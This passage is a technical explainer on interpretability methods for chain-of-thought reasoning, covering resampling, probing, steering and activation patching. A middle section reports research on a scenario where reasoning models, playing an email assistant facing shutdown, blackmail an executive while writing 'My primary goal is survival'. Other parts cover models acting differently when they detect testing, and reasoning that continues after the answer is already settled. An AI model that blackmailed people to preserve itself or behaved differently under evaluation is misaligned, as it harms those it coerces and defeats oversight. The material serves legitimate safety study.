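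The filler control matters most for decisions with two options. Any changed answer is then the target answer, so the flip-to-target rate can't separate the effect of the edit's content from the effect of broken format. This is less of a problem for the Zorb question, which has more than two possible answers. Replacing "Mek" with dots might well produce a wrong name, but dots give the model no reason to choose "Brin" over other wrong names. If replacing "Mek" with "Sava" produces "Brin" much more often than filler does, broken format can't explain the difference.

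## Resampling the reasoning instead of editing it

The model would almost never have written a hand-made edit such as "The keeper of Zorb is Sava", so its reaction may be weak evidence of how it ordinarily reasons. Researchers call text on-policy if the model generated it in that context, and off-policy if someone else wrote or altered it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) counts an edit as on-policy only if the model could plausibly have produced it from the reasoning so far. By that standard, even a sentence the model wrote becomes off-policy when an experimenter pastes it into a different chain of reasoning.

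Models process their own text differently from text written by other models. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave each of five chat models its own answers to 20 prompts and the other four models' answers to the same prompts. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was near zero in models of about two billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

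Some models can also distinguish replaced text from their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which the experimenters had replaced one of the assistant's turns. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling replaced turns from original ones, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement. A smooth continuation is therefore poor evidence that a model mistook an edit for its own text. A single altered sentence may, however, be harder to detect than a whole replaced turn.

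### How resampling works

The alternative is to let the model write the replacement. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this at individual tokens, and Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did it for whole sentences:

1. Take a finished chain of thought and pick a sentence S.
2. Cut the chain just before S and sample 100 continuations. Each begins with a new sentence T and runs to an answer.
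3. Sample another 100 continuations from just after S, so that S stays in place.
4. From the set without S, keep only the continuations in which T differs in meaning from S.
5. Compare the answers in the two sets.

For the fourth step, a small separate model turns each sentence into a vector. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and resampled sentences. The importance of S is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

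importance(S) = sum over answers a of p_without(a) × ln [ p_without(a) / p_with(a) ]

This is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose S is "The keeper of Zorb is Mek", and the model is unreliable on this question. With S in place, 90 of the 100 continuations answer "Tolu" and 10 answer "Brin". With S removed, 60 continuations state the same fact in other words. The other 40 begin differently, and half of them answer "Tolu" and half "Brin". Then

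importance(S) = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51

Without the filter, the 60 restatements would dilute the result. If the model also answers "Tolu" after 90% of them, the answers across the full set split 74 to 26 and the divergence falls to 0.10.

### Plans matter more than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, averaging 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had higher importance than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

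The ranking changed when the researchers cut the chain at each sentence and forced an immediate answer, as in a truncation test. Calculations then had the largest effect. A plan rarely contains the answer, so it does little to improve an answer forced right after it. Yet the plan determines which calculation the model does next, and once the model has chosen a calculation, carrying it out may be almost automatic.

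One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20, overlooking that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 19, falls over sentences 6 to 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the improvement because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

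### Steps that come back

The filter checks only the sentence at the cut. A model may write something else there, then return to the old idea two sentences later, just as it can repair an inserted mistake. Macar and colleagues therefore search the rest of each continuation for the closest match to the removed sentence. If they find one, they cut there and resample, repeating this until the idea no longer returns. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds it survives. Their stricter importance measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which nothing similar to S appears at any later point.

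They used these measures to study a scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues' work at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, a company's email assistant. The emails show that the company will wipe Alex at 5pm, that an executive named Kyle controls the wipe, and that Kyle is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, Macar and colleagues took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

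Statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which appear in many of these chains and look like an explanation of the blackmail, had the lowest resilience of any kind of sentence in all four models. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 is roughly a shift from 50% to 53%. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher, whereas the ordinary importance measure had given all kinds of sentences similar scores.

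The high score for plans may come partly from selecting continuations by what happened after the cut. A model can hardly blackmail Kyle without writing a plan to do so somewhere, so the continuations in which no such plan ever appears will mostly be ones that ended without blackmail. The same selection would, if anything, inflate the score of the survival statements, so their low score is more convincing. However, that score measures only the effect of the statements, not of the threat itself. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, and a model could react to them without ever writing about survival. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't take it as definitive evidence about whether current models have a drive to preserve themselves.

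### Comparing off-policy and on-policy insertions

Macar and colleagues also compared the two kinds of intervention. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern, into the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another model or a different chain by the same model. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning.

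The off-policy sentences had effects close to zero on how often the model chose blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Macar and colleagues also classified how the text changed immediately around each insertion, and repeated this on mathematics problems:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan shift |
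|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. But its plans shifted at nearly equal rates, so the large difference in final decisions must come mostly from how the plans developed afterwards. In mathematics, the model ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled ones most often, although the resampled ones had a slightly larger average effect on a five-point scale. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. If so, the objection to handwritten edits is weaker for the arithmetic experiments that dominate the literature than for tests of decisions.

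In slides from 2026, Macar and colleagues propose that a model overrides an off-policy sentence because it treats the sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". Their data seem to favour the second explanation, since the model ignored its own sentences from other chains slightly more often than handwritten ones in both the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the specific idea before it, while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere. Resampling may therefore have an advantage partly because its sentences are more relevant to the preceding text.

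### Whether a reader can spot the important steps

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text of a step reveals its measured importance. They object that the divergence doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it, and that it can grow when probability shifts between irrelevant answers. Their own measure is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

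advantage(S) = P(original answer | S kept) − P(original answer | chain cut before S)

They estimated each probability from 50 continuations. Unlike importance, the advantage can be positive or negative, and its comparison includes continuations that happen to restate S. In the Zorb example, the advantage for the original answer "Tolu" would be 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16.

In one reasoning chain on a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability of its final answer didn't change. A similar remark about the coordinates of point A led the model to find a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

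Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than ten points. For Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps qualified. They asked other language models to judge which steps were consequential by reading the text, and scored these judges by the area under the precision–recall curve. Guessing would score about 0.02, and noise in the measurements limits even a perfect judge to roughly 0.6. The best untrained judge scored a ninth of that upper limit. Judges trained on the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 for chains that ended in a wrong answer, but at most 0.10 for chains that ended in a correct one. The higher scores may partly reflect an easy cue, since models often introduce a wrong answer in the final step.

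These judges were language models, and a more capable reader might do better. But advantage depends on what else the model might have written at that point, and a single transcript doesn't show those alternatives. A person who monitors a model by reading one chain of reasoning can't see them either.

### When a step has no measured importance

A step can have a low score even when the answer depends on it. Suppose the model writes "Mek" in all 100 continuations. Resampling the step then changes nothing, so its advantage is zero. Bogdan and colleagues' measure has no different sentences to compare, and they warn that it becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten. Yet the model may read "Mek" from the text every time and answer "Brin" if someone changes it to "Sava". Du and colleagues make the same point about a subexpression in a logic problem, which can be necessary for the answer and still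 have zero advantage. Only an off-policy intervention can test reliance on steps that a model always writes.

A model's answer can therefore be predictable before the model has reached it. With Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode switched on, 61% of chains were likely to end correctly from the first step, up from 24% with it off. These measurements show only that the model will probably reach the correct answer, perhaps by writing out steps it needs, although Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins.

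Two studies of hints together suggest that a sentence in the reasoning can carry influence that the prompt makes redundant. When Du and colleagues added a cue to questions about moral judgement, the share of chains with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, because the cue largely settled the answer in advance. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B had written for hinted questions without mentioning the hint. Like Zaman and Srivastava, they pasted this reasoning below the question without the hint, but they did so in growing portions. Over 40 questions, the hinted answer generally became gradually more common as they pasted more, so the sentences carried the hint's influence even though no single one was usually decisive. The pasted text is off-policy by their own definition, since the model wrote it for a different prompt. The two studies also used different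 models and questions.

### Cost, and what stays hidden

At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) report in *Forking Fast* that analysing a single chain often takes millions of tokens. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. They found that the distribution of answers usually changes slowly along a chain, with occasional sharp jumps. By pooling neighbouring positions between jumps, they cut the number of samples needed to about an eighth, with a small increase in error. Pooling did not help around the largest jumps, which are often the most interesting.

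Resampling also doesn't show how a sentence has its effect inside the model. Like any text edit, replacing S changes both words and hidden states, and the importance score doesn't separate their effects. In another experiment, Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results correlated weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average.

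Behaviour can even persist after resampling removes the sentences that seem to explain it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until a detector found no mention of being tested. One model still used type hints 7.0% more often in test-like tasks, and a smaller one 65.3% more often. The difference must have come from wording the detector missed, directly from the prompt, or from hidden states at the reasoning tokens that carried information the text didn't express.

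## Reading an answer from hidden states before it is written

Resampling can suggest that hidden states contain information missing from the text, but it can't identify that information. To find out what it is, researchers train probes on the hidden states to predict something about the run, such as the answer the model will give several hundred words later.

Suppose the Zorb question becomes "Is Tolu the rival of the keeper of Zorb?", and a researcher writes a thousand yes-or-no questions of this kind with different names and facts. The model reasons in writing and answers each one. For every question, the researcher saves the hidden state h at the last token before the reasoning starts and labels it with the answer the model eventually gave, right or wrong. A common choice of probe is logistic regression:

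P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The experimenter adjusts the vector w and the number b until the predictions fit the labels on half of the questions, then tests the predictions on the other half. A simpler method sets w to the average state of the "yes" cases minus the average state of the "no" cases, and scores a new state by how closely it points along w. In both methods, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, so the experimenter can later shift the model's hidden state along it.

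The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

### What a score has to beat

Accuracy can mislead when one label is rare. In the conversations that Mendi and Bent used, the assistant should speak at only about 13% of moments, so a classifier that always predicted silence would be right about 87% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

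A probe may also memorise its training examples. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gave each word an arbitrary label, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. Two probes identified parts of speech almost equally well, with accuracies of 97.3% and 97.2%, but scored 92.8% and 71.2% on the arbitrary labels. The second probe, which was linear, memorised much less, so its part-of-speech score is much better evidence about the hidden states. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that linear probes generally show a larger gap between the two scores than non-linear ones. A related control shuffles the labels among the examples and retrains the probe. When Mendi and Bent did this for a probe with five categories, it scored 0.29, although guessing should give 0.20, so they used 0.29 as the baseline.

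Testing on held-out problems guards against memorisation too, provided the researcher chooses the layer without using those problems. If the researcher picks the layer with the best test score out of dozens, that score will be somewhat too high by luck alone. Probes trained on states from many points in a chain can also score well just by detecting how far along the chain a state comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling labels only among states at the same position.

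The most important control for early decoding is a text-only baseline, a classifier given only the words of the prompt. Mendi and Bent's baseline used word frequencies and predicted Qwen3-8B's decision to speak or stay silent with an AUROC of 0.631. A probe on the hidden states before the reasoning scored 0.664, barely better. Without the baseline, the probe's score might have been mistaken for evidence of a weak early decision. They also found that the speak and stay-silent examples came partly from different sources, so a probe trained on the mixed set could score well by detecting the source. The figures above come from comparisons within a single source type.

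### Decoding a decision before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, 2026) probed five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions on four tasks, such as whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism. The probes used the difference between average states at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the model's own text. Each probe had 500 training questions and 500 test questions.

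The table gives averages over the five models. The last column is the gain in accuracy when the models reason before answering.

| Task | AUROC before the reasoning | Range across models | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Sports plausibility | 0.910 | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points |
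| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues infer that models often settle on an answer in advance, except where they need the reasoning to compute it. The tasks at the two extremes of the table fit this, but those in the middle fit less well, because reasoning helped almost as much on sports as on logic while the sports answers were far easier to decode. Within the logic task, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, and had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest.

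A likely reason is that a probe can predict a model's answer by detecting features of the correct answer. This works better the more often the model is right, whether or not the model has reached an answer yet. For example, one anachronism question puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. If the hidden state encodes that mismatch, a probe can use it to predict "yes". Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes detect general concepts like "implausible" instead of a stored answer. They had no text-only baseline to measure how well the text alone predicts the answer.

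To check whether the models needed their reasoning, the researchers replaced it with an ellipsis in 50 correct runs per model and task. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, which supports the idea that the models commit to an answer early. But for Gemma 2 9B on the sports task, 52% changed, although the probe had scored 0.956. The broken format may explain some of those changes, since the same model got 78% right when the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning.

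In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models trained to reason at length decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two datasets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, linear probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and dataset, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC fell early in the reasoning, at around the 5% point, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The decision decoded before the reasoning matched the one decoded at the end more than 80% of the time.

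These prompts also contain strong clues to the answer. Some When2Call requests come with an empty list of tools, so no call is possible. In BFCL, requests that no tool fits and requests that a tool can solve come from separate subsets, the kind of mixture that Mendi and Bent warn about. A high score before the reasoning therefore partly measures how well the model has encoded the request.

Mendi and Bent's own probe matched their text baseline through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. In a version of the model fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, a probe decoded the decision from the prompt's hidden states at 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone, so their method can find an early decision when there is one. However, on full conversations instead of three-line extracts, they found a modest early signal beyond the baseline. The late rise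 is also hard to interpret, because by then the model may have written its decision down, and the probe may only be reading the hidden states of those words.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the whole chain in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, and from the harder GPQA Diamond. At each point in the chain they compared three ways to predict the final answer:

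- a probe on the hidden states so far
- forced answering, which cuts the chain and makes the model choose at once
- a monitor, another language model that reads the text so far and says which answer it points to, if any

A linear probe on single tokens reached only 31.9% accuracy, where chance is about 28%. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token's hidden state and combines the states into one prediction. Its accuracy averaged 88.0% across positions in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains. Cox and colleagues succeeded with a simpler probe, but theirs had to work at only one fixed position.

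On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were both accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor became accurate only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the chain. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. For example, when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. At every step, the probe assigned more than 90% probability to the eventual answer.

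In other cases, the probe's prediction changed during the reasoning. On a question about printing in Python 3, the probe favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2 until the model wrote about the difference between the versions, when both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered were about half as common in chains where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045 in other chains). Whether these steps came just before or just after a shift in the probe's prediction varied by model and dataset.

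The gap between probe and monitor exaggerates how much the model conceals. The monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" when in doubt, whereas the probe has access to hidden states in which the model may already have solved it. On an easy question, a reader who could work out the answer would predict DeepSeek-R1's choice without seeing any reasoning. Boppana and colleagues also retrained the attention probe on random labels and got chance accuracy. They conclude that the probe reads out information and doesn't compute the answer. The control rules out memorisation, but it can't rule out computation by the probe, because random labels give it no answer to compute. A probe trained on real labels could still combine two pieces of information that the model had not yet put together.

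Forced answering is stronger evidence here because the model itself produces the answer, but an abrupt cut can confuse a model, especially a small one. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) cut the chains of two small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 14% after the second step, 27% after the third and 56% after the full chain. Even allowing for some confusion, these models seem to have built up their answers step by step. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used truncation to find the step at which a model's forced answer stops changing, then trained a probe to recognise that step. In most settings, the probe fired at the right step or just after it in more than 90% of chains, including on kinds of problem it wasn't trained on.

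Probes like these can save computation. By stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the attention probe was 95% confident, Boppana and colleagues kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. But the answer came from the probe, so this shows that the hidden states contain enough information to answer, not that the model would have used that information.

### Steering along the decoded direction

The usual way to find out is to steer the model along the probe's direction w at one layer:

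h′ = h + α × w

A positive α pushes the answer towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". If adding the direction changes the answer far more often than adding an unrelated vector of the same length does, the direction specifically influences the answer.

Cox and colleagues did this at every token after the prompt, with α up to 20 in either direction. The probe's direction always changed more answers than random directions at right angles to it, most clearly in the two largest models. The random directions also changed answers, and as α grew, the share they changed generally levelled off near 50%, which is what a model would produce on yes-or-no questions if it were guessing.

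Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the decision to call a tool. The figures below are the share of 100 held-out requests on which the decision flipped at the strongest setting, α = 12 (30 for GLM on BFCL).

| Model and requests | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

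A control direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, with a similar size of activation, flipped no decisions, which is a cleaner control result than Cox and colleagues obtained.

In one of Cox and colleagues' examples, a model originally reasoned correctly about a sentence in which Lionel Messi shoots a free throw. Under steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. The researchers call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow. For example, a model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, a judge model found 47 confabulations, 40 cases of non-entailment and 108 answers with both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues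 argue that coherent confabulation shows the models could still reason, but the 108 answers that failed in both ways, more than half the sample, look like the general breakdown they wanted to rule out.

The tool-use models were more coherent. A user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a call, it argued that the user must have wanted the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the 62 flips induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. When the steering suppressed a call, the model more often hesitated at length. In one case, it reasoned that it shouldn't search for a salon in Pleasanton because the user hadn't named the state.

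Esakkiraja and colleagues describe these invented reasons as rationalisation of a decision already made. But the reasons come before the tool call in the text, so the steering could equally have changed the decision through them. The steering was active at every reasoning token, so it may have made the model write a false premise, from which the call then followed in the ordinary way. One result in Qwen3-4B favours this reading. The strongest steering flipped only 18% to 29% of decisions when reasoning was switched off, compared with 26% to 62% when it was on. If the steering set the decision directly and the reasoning only justified it afterwards, switching reasoning on shouldn't make the decision so much easier to flip. An experimenter could test between the two accounts by pasting the steered reasoning into an unsteered run and checking whether the model still makes the new decision.

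Non-entailment looks like better evidence that steering changed the answer without going through the written reasoning, since that reasoning doesn't support the new answer. But Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens where the model states its answer, and they acknowledge that this may have directly affected the choice of the final word. Stopping the steering just before the answer would show whether it did.

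### Steering the use of a single step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tried to steer something different: whether the model uses a given step it has already written. They first needed a score for use. Corrupting a step and checking the answer misses steps that duplicate others. If the model has written "The keeper of Zorb is Mek" and later checks the fact, corrupting only the check may change nothing, because the first statement still supports the answer. They therefore corrupt each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those corrupted as well. After each version they force an answer and record the probability of the model's original answer, y:

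necessity = P(y | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps intact, step corrupted)

sufficiency = P(y | earlier steps corrupted, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps corrupted, step corrupted)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose corrupting the check alone lowers the probability of "Tolu" from 0.98 to 0.96. When the earlier step already reads "Sava", the probability of "Tolu" is 0.70 with the check intact and 0.20 with it corrupted. The score is then ½ × (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26, nearly all of it from sufficiency. The actual experiments mostly used mathematics. They corrupted a step by changing its numbers by up to three, or by removing the step from the text if it had no numbers.

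Most steps score very low. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super's steps and had it answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy.

"Decorative" may overstate this result. The score uses an answer forced immediately after the step. In Bogdan and colleagues' comparison, this method made plans look unimportant, although they determined what the model calculated next. A low score can also mean that the model already gave its answer a probability near 1, so no single edit could change that probability much. Mendi and Bent found that measures of this kind fall to zero for that reason.

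To steer the model, Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of steps scoring at least 0.9, subtracted the average for steps scoring zero, and added the difference to the hidden states of a corrupted step's tokens at one layer. In the engagement test, the model had ignored the corrupted step and answered correctly, and steering succeeded if it made the model answer wrongly. In the disengagement test, the corrupted step had misled the model, and steering in the opposite direction succeeded if it restored the right answer. They computed the direction from one set of competition problems. The flip rates below are for MATH at the best layer, with the rates for a random vector of equal length in brackets.

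| Model | Engagement | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.8% (2.0%) | 69.2% (30.2%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% (5.0%) | 54.2% (47.9%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 59.5% (21.5%) | 56.3% (44.6%) |

The engagement results are well above the random baseline, but the test counts any wrong answer as a success, not just the one that the corrupted step implies. The steering may have made the model use the step, or it may have disrupted the model's arithmetic in a way that random vectors don't. The disengagement test is more specific because it counts only the right answer, but random vectors do nearly as well as the steering direction in two of the three models. This suggests that almost any disturbance at a misleading step can stop the model from following it. The Qwen model gives convincing results on both tests. Steering towards use also raised attention to the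 step by 193% on average, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 32%, which fits the idea that the direction affects how much later tokens draw on the step. Zhao and colleagues present their direction as proof that such a direction exists, not as the best one available.

### What a steering result supports

If steering along a direction changes the answer as intended and a matched control does not, the direction can influence the answer through some path in the network. The model may not rely on that direction without steering, though, because strong enough steering can create an effect that ordinary variation along the direction never produces.

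The size of the added vector helps to judge this. Because w is the gap between the average "tool" state and the average "no tool" state, adding it once would move a typical state from one group to the other. Esakkiraja and colleagues' main results come from adding 12 or 30 times w at every token. At α = 4, the smallest multiple they tried, only 6% to 16% of Qwen3-4B's decisions flipped. Zhao and colleagues added their vector just once, so their results are less open to this objection, although they built it from the most extreme steps.

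Failed steering is harder to interpret than successful steering. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. On the anachronism task, the probe scored above 0.9, but steering worked no better than it did with random directions. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on the text they write and less on any early leaning toward an answer. That may be right, but steering could also have failed because later layers use a different direction from the one that best separates the two groups of states, or because the model recovered its original answer by attending to the prompt again. Jia and Mu's weak steering results could have the same explanations.

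*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used probes to predict from the first reasoning step whether a chain would go wrong, before any error appeared in the text, with an AUROC of 0.79. Four kinds of intervention failed to correct the errors, and the paper concludes that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. In one of the four, putting hidden states from correct chains into wrong ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. An intervention this destructive can't show that the signal has no causal role.

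A fairer test of what the model ordinarily relies on would keep its hidden states within the range it produces by itself. In the yes-or-no version of the Zorb question, the experimenter could run the variant prompt in which the answer is "no", measure how far its hidden state lies along w, and set the original run's hidden state to the same value along w. If the answer then becomes "no", the model relies on a difference that occurs between the two prompts without intervention.

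## Replacing hidden states at the reasoning tokens

In activation patching, the experimenter copies in a hidden state that the model computed on a different input, whereas steering adds a constructed vector, often much larger than the model would produce in an ordinary run. The copied state is ordinary, but combining it with the rest of the run is not. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that measuring the effect of reasoning in such ways can change that effect.

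### The procedure

1. Build a counterfactual pair, an original prompt and a variant.
2. Run the model on the variant and save its hidden states (the source run).
3. Run the model on the original and record the output (the baseline run).
4. Choose a layer and one or more token positions.
5. Run the original again, but overwrite the states at that layer and those positions with the saved ones. The model computes everything after them as usual.
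6. Compare the output with the outputs of the two unpatched runs, then repeat for other layers and positions.

In the baseline run of the Zorb example, Mek is the keeper, and the model writes "Mek" and answers "Tolu". In the source run, Sava is the keeper, and the model writes "Sava" and answers "Brin". The experimenter takes the hidden states at "Sava" as they enter a layer, such as layer 9, uses them to replace the states at "Mek" in the baseline run, and lets the model continue. If it now answers "Brin", the states at the written step carried the keeper's identity into the answer.

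A patch may also shift the model towards "Brin" without changing its answer. To measure this, researchers use the model's scores for each token, called logits. The logit difference here is the score of "Brin" minus the score of "Tolu". The recovered fraction is then

R = (patched − baseline) / (source − baseline)

Suppose the logit difference is −6 in the baseline run, +4 in the source run and +1.5 in the patched run. Then R = (1.5 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.75. An R of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an R of 1 means it had as much effect as changing the prompt. The model gives "Brin" a higher probability than the other answer when the logit difference is above zero, which in this example happens when R is above 0.6.

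### Choosing the pair and the measure

Some early studies added random noise to the starting vectors of the important words instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping those words for similar ones. When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

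Zhang and Nanda also studied a smaller model, GPT-2 small, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the correct name, and on ordinary prompts they give it an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers swapped names, these heads attended to the new correct name in the same way. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Noise therefore removes the information and also disrupts the mechanism under study, so Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words.

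The difference between the two inputs determines what a patch can detect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation shows where it handles the language. Similarly, a pair of inputs with different keepers of Zorb can reveal states that distinguish Mek from Sava, but not states that only indicate that the answer is a name.

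Both papers prefer the logit difference to the probability of an answer. Suppose a weaker patch raises the logit difference from −6 to −2, so that R is 0.4. If "Brin" and "Tolu" are the only plausible answers, the probability of "Brin" rises from 0.2% to 12%, and R calculated from probabilities is only 0.12. For the stronger patch, it would be 0.83 instead of 0.75. Probabilities make partial effects look negligible and exaggerate effects near the point where the model's top answer changes. They also can't fall below zero, which hides the effect of any component that lowers the logit of an already unlikely answer.

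Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can improve when a patch simply damages the model. If a patch destroyed the model's preference between the two names, the logit difference would be 0 and R would be 0.6, even though the patch had transferred no information about Sava. They advise checking the scores of the two answers separately.

The same ambiguity affects any study that records only how far the original answer's probability falls. "Tolu" can lose probability because "Brin" gains it, or because the model no longer has a coherent answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane argue that a fall in performance shows that the reasoning tokens matter, but not that a particular step carries its content into the answer. The flip-to-target rate avoids this problem, but it counts only patches that change the answer to the target, so it can miss small contributions. A sensible design would use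 the logit difference to choose a layer, then test that layer on new examples with the flip-to-target rate.

### Patching in either direction

The experimenter can also copy states the other way, from the Mek run into the Sava run, and this can give a different result. Suppose that the model, like Pearl's patient, needs both causes, and answers "Brin" only if the prompt and the written step both point to Sava. Copying the Sava states into the Mek run at that step leaves the answer as "Tolu", so the step seems not to matter. But the step does matter, because the model stops answering "Brin" in the Sava run when the Mek states are copied in there.

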